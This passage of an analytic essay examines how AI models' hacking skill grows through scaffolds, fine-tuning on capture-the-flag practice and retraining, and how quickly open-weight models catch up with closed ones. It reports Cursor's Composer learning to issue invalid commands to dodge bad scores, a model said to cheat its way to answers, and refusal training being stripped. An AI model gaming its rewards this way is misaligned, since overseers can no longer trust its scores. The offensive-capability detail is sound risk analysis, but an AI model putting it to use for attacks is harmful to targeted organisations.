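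A better scaffold can still bring out skill that a model already has. For example, documents and a detailed prompt raised GPT-4's success at hacking vulnerable websites from 13% to 73%. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-5.2-Codex knew the individual techniques for a long attack but couldn't reliably put them in order and adapt them. Irregular says that finding the best the model could do might take other scaffolds. An attacker might find a better one months after the release, and the same model would then seem more dangerous.

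The most direct test of what an attacker could add to a model is *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), by a group led by Princeton researchers. The group tried to improve the hacking skill of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, without help from a person or a stronger model. They compared five methods, four of which did not change the model's weights.

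| Method | What the attacker changes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | How many times the model tries a task | Unchanged |
| Longer attempts | How many actions it may take in each try | Unchanged |
| Prompt rewriting | The task instructions, after each failure | Unchanged |
| Workflow search | The order of planning, tool use and other steps | Unchanged |
| Self-training | The model itself, using its own successes | Changed |

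The test used 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The unimproved agent solved 58% of them with one attempt at each. Wei and colleagues then allowed themselves eight hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, to improve it, at a cost of less than $36. The best method raised the score by more than 40%, from 58% to above 81%.

Much of that increase came from allowing several attempts per task. The starting score allows only one, while the improved score counts a task as solved if any attempt worked, so a single attempt didn't become 40% more likely to succeed.

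Prompt rewriting worked best, outperforming repeated attempts alone. After each failure, the model read the record of what it had tried and rewrote the instructions for the next attempt, which otherwise started fresh. This closely resembles Patel's saxophone lesson, in which each new student gets only the last one's notes, though here the notes helped.

They helped with the same task, though. A note such as "the password isn't in this file" gives the model information about that target for its next attempt, but doesn't make it better at hacking other targets. Patel's worker gets better at the job in general, but this experiment doesn't show that a model's notes from one target would help it with another.

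The improvements from workflow search and self-training carried over to new tasks. Wei and colleagues developed them on 54 practice tasks and tested them on the other 36. In workflow search, the model proposed new ways of organising the agent's work and kept those that scored well on the practice tasks. Results varied a lot between proposals, but the best workflows beat the original without any change to the model's weights.

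In self-training, the group fine-tuned the model on 33 records of its own successful attempts, which improved its performance on tasks it hadn't seen. Too much of this training made the model's attempts less varied, so retrying helped it less. Self-training requires access to the weights and is a small batch retraining done by the attacker instead of the developer. It shows that training can add lessons from hacking to a model's weights without continual learning.

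The methods that need the least computing power work only if the attacker can retry. Someone with a copy of a program can attack it hundreds of times on their own machine without anyone noticing. But a company's login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and failed attempts may alert the defenders. Wei and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at such targets, which rules out retrying and prompt rewriting. They suggest that the attacker could first study the target, build a copy and practise on that. This could work well for standard software but less well for a large corporate network that the attacker knows little about.

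A model's weights also affect how well it uses notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that includes irrelevant notes in its answers where Claude ignores them. Such a model could waste hours on a new network applying lessons that only fit the last one. Software around the model can help with long notes. A reader of the essay describes a scaffold that stores documents outside the context and lets the model search them with code or call copies of itself to read parts of them. With this scaffold, GPT-5 did much better on long documents at about the same median cost, but took several times as long.

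### What a frozen model misses

A model's built-in knowledge ends when its training data does. A comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning* puts this cutoff at May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6. The model came out in February 2026, so its knowledge was about nine months out of date at release and about 15 months out of date by August 2026.

In that time, researchers publish many new flaws that are missing from the model's weights. This gap is the easiest to fill with documents. GPT-4 exploited far more published flaws when it had their official descriptions. Rohlf suspected that it mostly copied other people's exploits, but copying would still let a frozen model keep up. The attacker only has to find out which software version the target runs and let the model search for published flaws in it.

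Retraining doesn't teach a model about flaws that nobody has published. A new model has to find them in the code, just as an old one does, and its skill matters much more than the date of its training data.

Documents may not fully close the gap. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the version of ExploitBench with recent vulnerabilities. This may be partly because its knowledge was out of date, though those flaws may simply have been harder.

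Changes in defences are harder to look up. A model can read about the new protections that software companies announce in their products. But those companies have less reason to publish the exact rules that trigger an alarm, and a company under attack is unlikely to tell outsiders which protections it has turned on. A frozen model may therefore rely on a trick that stopped working months ago. It can discover this by experiment, as the Astra models did with unfamiliar services in Zero Energy, but on a monitored network the experiment may reveal the attacker.

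Retraining would only partly solve this, because unpublished text can't easily enter the training data. The developer would have to build practice environments with up-to-date defences, or learn from records of real attacks. An attacker who buys the same security product and practises against it could learn some of the same lessons without waiting for a release.

A model can also easily lose what it learns from a failed operation. The scaffold can save a complete log, but a long operation may produce more text than the next session can load. The model therefore has to select what to put in its notes, often before it is clear what will matter. It may record that a command failed but leave out the odd delay just before the alarm. If the attacker kept the full log, a later session could find the delay there, but only if the model looked for it.

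A hacker who has failed fifty times also develops a sense of which approaches are likely to fail, and may not be able to explain it. Notes on those failures are a poor substitute for that sense if the model has to reason through them again each time. If *Prosaic Continual Learning* is right about what notes can supply, a frozen model can keep learning about a target but needs new weights to become a better hacker in general.

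Public notes can eventually reach those weights. The commenter who gave the May 2025 cutoff recommends publishing documentation so that the next generation of models will train on it. Those models could also train on detailed public write-ups of attacks, which would then help everyone who uses them. A criminal group's private notes would help only that group, unless the developer could see the group's sessions and chose to train on them.

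None of the studies discussed here measured these gains and losses directly by testing one unchanged model repeatedly over several months. An open-weight model would be best for this, because researchers could keep the file and be sure the weights hadn't changed. After repeating the original test, they could add newer tools, a larger budget and recent documents one at a time.

The most informative test would let the model build up notes on some targets for months and then try it on unrelated ones. If its scores on the unrelated targets rose, the notes would be giving a frozen model general skill. That would contradict the sceptical argument's premise that such a model can't learn anything lasting from experience.

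## What retraining adds, and how often it happens

Retraining is the only proven way to make a model a better hacker in general. Nobody has yet shown that notes can do this for a model whose weights are frozen. Developers can add hacking skill at several stages of training, but they publish far more about the results than about their methods. Anthropic, for instance, cut passages from the public version of a 2026 risk report because it thought they would reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse its models.

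### Newer text and checkable tasks

The simplest addition is newer text. A later training cutoff brings in recent software, recently published flaws and people's accounts of how they exploited them. Developers often give the cutoff date but rarely a breakdown of the text, so outsiders can't work out how much the newer text contributes to hacking skill.

Retraining probably contributes little to the discovery of zero-days. The oldest one in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, so an earlier model could have read the same code.

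Reinforcement learning is a likelier source of that kind of skill. It needs a way to score each attempt, and hacking has unusually good ones. A flag is either right or wrong. For memory flaws, a tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. When Anthropic used it to check 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, all were real. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a way of testing models, but a developer could also reward a model for confirmed crashes, without paying anybody to grade them. Large developers mostly don't disclose how much of this they do. OpenAI named the broad kinds of task it used to train GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but outsiders can learn little from that about how many involved security.

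### Two open experiments with security practice

The best public evidence on security practice comes from two experiments by researchers at Monash University and Amazon, who published their methods and scores.

Both use capture-the-flag challenges. Organisers often shut down their servers after a competition, which leaves nothing to practise on, but contestants publish write-ups of their solutions. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang et al., 2025) turned 6,188 write-ups into practice sessions without running any of the challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, played the contestant and saw only the challenge. Another copy had the write-up and the flag. It played the computer, making up plausible output for each command, and could give a small hint when the contestant got stuck. *Cyber-Zero* kept the sessions that reached the right flag and passed several other checks, then dropped the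 longest of these, which left 9,464.

The follow-up, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used working targets. Software rebuilt 658 archived challenges in about half a second each, while an expert can take an hour to rebuild one. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then solved 274 of them, sometimes with a write-up as a hint. The researchers deleted the hints from the records of the models' attempts and kept at most two successes per challenge, which left 486 training examples.

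In both experiments, the group trained Qwen3 models on the successful sessions with supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning for later work. The largest model had 32 billion weights.

| Qwen3-32B | Training examples | School-level tasks | University-level | Professional-level | All 323 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before security training | 0 | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 9,464 | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
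| After CTF-Dojo | 486 | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |

The percentages correspond to 71 tasks solved before training, 108 after Cyber-Zero and 103 after CTF-Dojo. All the models used the same scaffold and had at most 40 turns per task, so the improvement came from the weights. Comparisons between commercial releases rarely isolate the weights this well. The group also kept the test challenges out of the training data.

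More attempts did not make up for the lack of Cyber-Zero training. On the university-level tasks, a smaller Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights solved 2.0% in one attempt and 3.0% in two. After the training, it solved 7.7% in one attempt, and it stayed ahead of the original version when both had up to five attempts.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with hacking. The practice sessions followed the format of the scaffold used in the tests, so the models also learned to issue commands in the way it required. They may also have improved by copying DeepSeek-V3, which helped produce the examples in both experiments and was better at hacking than the untrained Qwen3 models. A developer that already has the best model couldn't gain this way. But the Cyber-Zero model ended up slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3, at 33.4% against 30.3%, so copying can't be the whole explanation, and the write-ups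 presumably added something.

Patel objected that nobody will build a training pipeline for every small skill a job requires. Software can now build many of the exercises used to teach hacking, but Zhuo and colleagues chose their archive partly because its challenges came in a standard format with notes on how to run them. Copying one company's network would take much more work, and what a model learned there might not apply anywhere else.

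### Lessons from users' sessions

Developers can also train a model on data from its use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and uses those to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint to see whether it has got worse, and releases it if the results are good. One cycle takes about five hours.

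The reported gains are small. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor was measuring whether users liked the edits, so these figures can't be compared with scores on hacking tests.

The training also rewarded some bad habits. Cursor originally threw out any example in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. At another point it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor found both problems and changed the scoring.

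A similar system for security work would have a clearer signal than user satisfaction, because an exploit either works or doesn't. But a developer that blocks malicious requests will see few complete attacks, and criminals who want privacy have good reason to run a model on their own machines. Most of the sessions available for training would probably come from defenders and ordinary programmers, though these could still teach a model a good deal about finding flaws.

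### Does hacking skill need its own training?

OpenAI's statements suggest that both targeted training and general improvements add to its models' cybersecurity skill. The company says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia, and it has since offered defenders a specialised model, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). But when it released GPT-5.2-Codex, it told customers that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity", as VentureBeat reported.

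Anthropic attributes its models' biggest jump in hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues write. In one experiment, they asked models to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181.

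They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level three. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

"Explicitly" is vague, however. A developer could leave out exercises labelled as hacking and still train a model to debug memory errors, fix security flaws and work persistently in a terminal. Ordinary pretraining text also contains plenty of material on exploits. Anthropic's statement rules out a dedicated programme of hacking practice, but the model could still have learned about hacking from its training data.

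Anthropic's later models are a better test. Quartz (2026) reports that the company withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8. NeuralTrust, a security company, gives both models' scores on a benchmark for finding flaws in open-source software. Opus 4.8 had some success on 38.5% of targets and Opus 5 on 79.4%. If Anthropic's account is accurate, general training doubled the score. The more powerful Mythos 5 got about 80%.

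Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. It produced four full exploits on the same test, while Mythos 5 produced 13. Perhaps exploit writing benefits more from dedicated practice, or perhaps Mythos 5 is a more capable model overall. Telling these explanations apart would require two models that differ only in their security training, and Anthropic hasn't released such a pair.

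Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a similar division between writing exploits and finding flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and put the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch was less sure whether the model was also ahead at finding flaws. Companies using it reported many more flaws, but they were also spending much more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, according to the maintainers. Earlier models may already have been good at finding flaws, which fits the idea that this skill improves with ordinary programming.

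One result in Cyber-Zero seems to contradict all this. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model that other researchers had trained intensively to fix software bugs. It solved 12.7% of the hacking tasks, while an ordinary model from the same family solved 23.2%. Cyber-Zero concludes that debugging skill doesn't transfer to security. The paper lists the ordinary model as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the CTF-Dojo study gives identical scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the kind of model SWE-agent-LM was built on. If CTF-Dojo's label is correct, the bug-fixing training nearly halved the model's hacking score.

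That is weak evidence against Anthropic's explanation. A smaller version of SWE-agent-LM scored zero because it could no longer follow the instructions, so its training seems to have been narrow enough to damage more general abilities. Large developers train on a much wider range of tasks. So a model can get better at one kind of programming without getting better at hacking, but broad improvement seems to improve hacking too.

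Developers can also try to limit a model's hacking skill while improving it overall. Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Claude Opus 4.7, ITPro reported. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though it was more capable overall. The effort may have worked, or the upgrade may have been too small to raise hacking skill much anyway.

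If hacking skill does largely follow from general training, the objection to preparing a model in advance is much weaker, because nobody has to foresee each skill an intruder will need. A company trying to sell a better programming assistant would also produce a model that is better at hacking, unless it worked to prevent this.

### How often new weights arrive

The leading developers release new weights every two months or so.

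| Earlier model | Later model | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November 2026 | About 10 weeks |

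The first interval comes from the publication dates of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The table may not be representative, so a count over a longer period is a useful check. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI released at least ten models with different version names. Ten releases make nine intervals in about 65 weeks, an average of about seven weeks each. Epoch AI has also found that the leading model on its general capabilities index stays in first place for a median of about seven weeks, though the model that replaces it may come from another company.

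Not every release brings more hacking skill. Opus 4.7 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview but was worse at hacking, so the wait for a better hacking model can be longer than the time between releases. It can also be shorter, since hacking skill improved between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

### The cost of waiting

How much does a frozen model lose by waiting for the next release? Suppose the best models' time horizon doubles every *D* months and releases come every *T* months. A model released today with horizon *h* stays at *h*. A hypothetical model that improved continuously along the same curve would reach *h* × 2^(T/D) just before the next release. The frozen model is therefore behind by a factor of at most

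2^(T/D).

With AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for *D*, a two-month wait gives 2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.3 and a twelve-month wait gives 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9. Estimates of *D* have varied, so the table also includes AISI's older figure of 8 months and a shorter value of 2.5 months, which seems possible with large token budgets.

| Time between releases | D = 8 months | D = 4.7 months | D = 2.5 months |
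|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 28 |

These are the gaps at the end of each wait, when they are largest. At the 4.7-month rate, the continuous model's lead over the two months would average a factor of only 1.16.

A factor of 1.3 makes little difference to most attacks. If the frozen model completes a task half the time, and reliability falls with task length as gradually as in the earlier estimate for Mythos Preview (β = 0.6), the continuous model's log-odds of success are higher by β × T/D, or 0.6 × 2/4.7 ≈ 0.26. This raises its chance of success from 50% to about 56%. After a year's wait, the same calculation gives 82%, so the gain depends heavily on the length of the wait, which is short at the present pace of releases.

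The true gap is somewhat larger, because developers finish a model before they release it. OpenAI was evaluating GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release. Adding that month to a two-month interval gives 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.6. Releases also don't fall exactly on the curve. Mythos Preview was far above it, so anyone using the previous best model just before April was further behind the next release than the formula predicts.

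The calculation's biggest assumption is that a continuously updated model would follow the same curve as the releases. A sceptic may well reject this. AISI's curve records what developers achieved with new methods, more data and more computing power, and nobody knows how quickly a model that learned on the job as a person does would improve. If its horizon doubled twice as fast, every 2.35 months, then after a year it would be ahead of even a newly released batch-trained model by

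2^(12/2.35 − 12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

More frequent releases couldn't close that gap, which would grow every month. But a model that learned only from its own sessions might improve more slowly than one with the developer's whole training programme behind it. Composer's modest gains are a reason to take that possibility seriously, though they come from one product outside security. The formula calculates the effect of delay by assuming that both kinds of model learn equally fast, so it can't be used to test whether they would.

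### When frequent batches become continual learning

A five-hour cycle would almost eliminate the effect of delay, since 2^(T/D) falls to about 1.001. Cursor's other model, Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, has had an even shorter cycle. Cursor reported that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

This may already be continual learning by the plain definition, because the model's experience in use changes it in a lasting way. It is also batch retraining on a much shorter cycle. Which name is right seems less important than what a worker's learning has that Composer's still lacks.

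Unlike a new employee, who notices that something went wrong and works out what to change, Composer doesn't choose its training data or its goals. Cursor's engineers decide which user reactions count as success, and they had to step in when Composer learned the wrong lessons. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add the new information without overwriting the old.

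The other difference is whether a deployed agent benefits from its own experience. Suppose an agent working in an unfamiliar network discovers that one administrator always reuses an old password. If its session is a million tokens in a batch of two billion, it makes up 0.05% of the data. Jackson and colleagues say their training signal is noisy and needs large batches, so the next checkpoint is unlikely to contain that password. The checkpoint might be slightly better at noticing reused passwords in general, but only if many other sessions contained the same lesson.

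This kind of retraining therefore improves general hacking skill more than knowledge of a particular target. Unlike a person's learning, it also improves every copy of the model at once. Patel himself expects learning from deployment to have diminishing returns. He writes that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. If the same is true of hacking, a developer might get most of the general lessons from a fairly small share of its users' sessions.

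A developer could narrow the gap by training separate versions for separate users. Cursor says it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Low-rank adaptation reduces the computation this takes, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares the memory each set needs to that of one short iPhone video. A group with an open-weight model could train its own set after every operation. Its agent would then learn from its own experience in batches, and the group would choose which experience to train on.

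Researchers are also working on models that change some of their weights while running. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates itself when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning method uses some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built with that method, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. The roboticist Chris Paxton wrote that it was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks".

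Very frequent batches would also leave outsiders little time to test each version. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran for four days, long enough for a developer on Composer's schedule to release 19 new checkpoints.

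## How long downloadable models take to catch up

A developer that updates its model every few hours can also switch it off, as long as the weights have never left its servers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026, after the US Department of Commerce told it to get a licence before providing them to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

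Once a developer releases an open-weight model, people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private machines. The developer can't see what those people are doing, ban them or take the model back. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily.

Once a downloadable model is published, attackers can use its hacking skill permanently and in private. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. It also judged that most other groups would almost certainly focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models.

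The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with a similar score. AISI published its first estimate in July 2026.

### AISI's estimate of the lag

AISI chose DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that seemed likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking when they came out. It tested them on its usual 70 narrow tasks and in ten runs on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. It then looked for the closed models with the most similar results.

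| Open-weight model | Closest on narrow tasks | Lag | Closest on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released from January to September 2025, found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking when it was released. Measuring the lag with the better open-weight model makes sense for estimating when attackers can first download a model with a given skill, since they need only one.

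GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, so the match wasn't due to a surplus of easy tasks. The downloadable models' closest closed counterparts also stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. V4-Pro's match is less exact. Import AI (2026) places it between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, which would put it five to eight months behind.

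### Why the lag is longer on a cyber range

GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model to reach step 7 of The Last Ones, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it got stuck. Because the steps form a chain, one weakness can lower an open-weight model's result to that of a much older closed model.

AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain its plan. A developer could perhaps teach a missing skill with some practice tasks, and the lag on the range would then shrink suddenly. Poor long-term planning would probably take more work to fix. AISI gives the range results less weight than results on narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

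According to Lawfare, an evaluation of an earlier open-weight model, Kimi 2.5, found a similar split. The model was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at most about two months older, on structured security tasks, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Open-weight models seem to catch up fastest on structured tasks, so a short lag there may make them seem closer to carrying out a whole attack than they are.

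### A shorter lag can hide a wider gap in skill

The fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 suggests that open-weight models are getting closer to the best closed ones. But closed models also began to improve faster over this period, and a month's delay costs more when they do. The formula for the wait between releases also applies to a lag of *L* months, which shortens the time horizon by a factor of

2^(L/D).

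For the 2025 models, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the doubling time, *D*, was 8 months. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that downloadable models have a time horizon 1.7 to 2.4 times shorter than the leading models. With the February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means a horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. The gap in skill may therefore have stayed the same or widened slightly while the lag fell. This comparison is rough because AISI measured the lags with success rates and completed steps, not time horizons.

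AISI also measures the lag backwards, by taking a new open-weight model and finding the age of the closed model it matches. A company defending its network wants to know how long it has before attackers can download the equivalent of today's best closed model. The two periods are about the same when progress is steady, but can differ greatly after a jump. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well ahead of Opus 4.6. AISI says its results can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

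### What the cheaper models cost to run

AISI also compared prices. The last column below covers only tasks that both models in the pair solved on every attempt.

| Closed model and its open-weight match | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | About $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | About $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

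These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real cost of computing may differ.

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one range run with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts are very useful for narrow tasks that allow retries, but much less useful on The Last Ones if the model gets stuck in the same place each time.

### Kimi K3

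Kimi K3 closed much of the remaining gap within weeks. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence.

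On The Last Ones range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average with 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Only four publicly released closed models had ever completed the attack.

The lag depends on which of these results one uses. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged about 16 steps, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 in April. Kimi K3's average is much closer to Opus 4.6's, which gives a lag of around five months. But if the test is whether a model has ever finished the attack, the lag is just over three months, from Mythos Preview in April to Kimi K3 in July.

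The average is better evidence than a single success. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so Opus 4.6 could have been as likely to finish as Kimi K3 but had worse luck.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. According to The Decoder, it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The US models reached the final stage of an exploit, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 didn't reach it on any.

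UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber skill is based only on ExploitBench. They also tested the US models without the safeguards that ordinary customers would face. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. For someone who can't get around a closed model's safeguards, the practical gap between the models is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

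An attacker who downloads a model's weights also needs hardware to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski give Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is more than 17 H100 chips hold. A state or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent enough chips. A lone hacker would probably have to pay somebody else to host the model, and so lose some privacy.

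### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench and got complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview produced them in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance. On this benchmark, GLM-5.3 matched the April jump in about four months. It was probably still far behind the closed models of its time, since the leading US models in the July assessment reached the final stage on about half the tasks.

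Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open-weight ones look dangerous, though reporting that a rival has matched its well-known model could also hurt its sales. In Anthropic's other tests, GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in only 4% of 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not succeeded on any of them. Working with researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw into a working exploit for $20.40. That took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

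Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals and found that it could still do most normal tasks. Attackers may not need to alter it, because the original model refused none of the attacks in Irregular's tests, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit.

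Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 long attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, built new routes through the simulated networks and fixed its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 did no better than GLM-5.3, the lag on these scenarios is at most about eight months.

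Irregular also found that some scores may partly reflect memorisation. In a separate test, it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had memorised much of the original code, which contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original helps a model spot what the tester changed, but not find flaws that were already there. But closed models do this too, so memorisation makes the lag look shorter only if open-weight models rely on it more.

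Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks it as the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, at a level that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Epoch's figure is probably the better guide to overall hacking skill, because it draws on multiple benchmarks while Anthropic's comes from one. Epoch AI puts the average lag on its index of general capability lower, at four months since January 2026.

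### When an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra

When AISI published the Zero Energy results in December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh forecast that open-weight models will likely have skills comparable to Astra's "during 2027", according to Help Net Security. He based this on a lag of "4-6 months", which he attributed to AISI. AISI's July study gave 4 to 7 months. Adding different lags to the release dates gives a rough estimate of when open-weight models will catch up.

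| Closed model | Plus 4 months | Plus 7 months | Plus 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |

AISI's range therefore suggests that an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh's forecast is much more cautious and would still come true if the lag were almost 16 months.

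The first row gives a partial check on the method. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August, at the start of the predicted period, but Epoch's wider measure suggests it hadn't caught up overall. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones only once, compared with three times for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. A downloadable equivalent of Astra seems more likely in the spring or summer of 2027 than in January, which would require the shortest of these lags to hold across another large jump. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading closed model released only in July, failed every run of Zero Energy.

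### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Computing power could hold open-weight developers back. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A developer whose budget just covers a leading model today could pay for only 29% to 50% of one next year if the budget stayed the same. Catching up costs less than leading, because the follower already knows that the result is possible and often roughly how to get it, but a shortfall growing at that rate will eventually slow the follower down.

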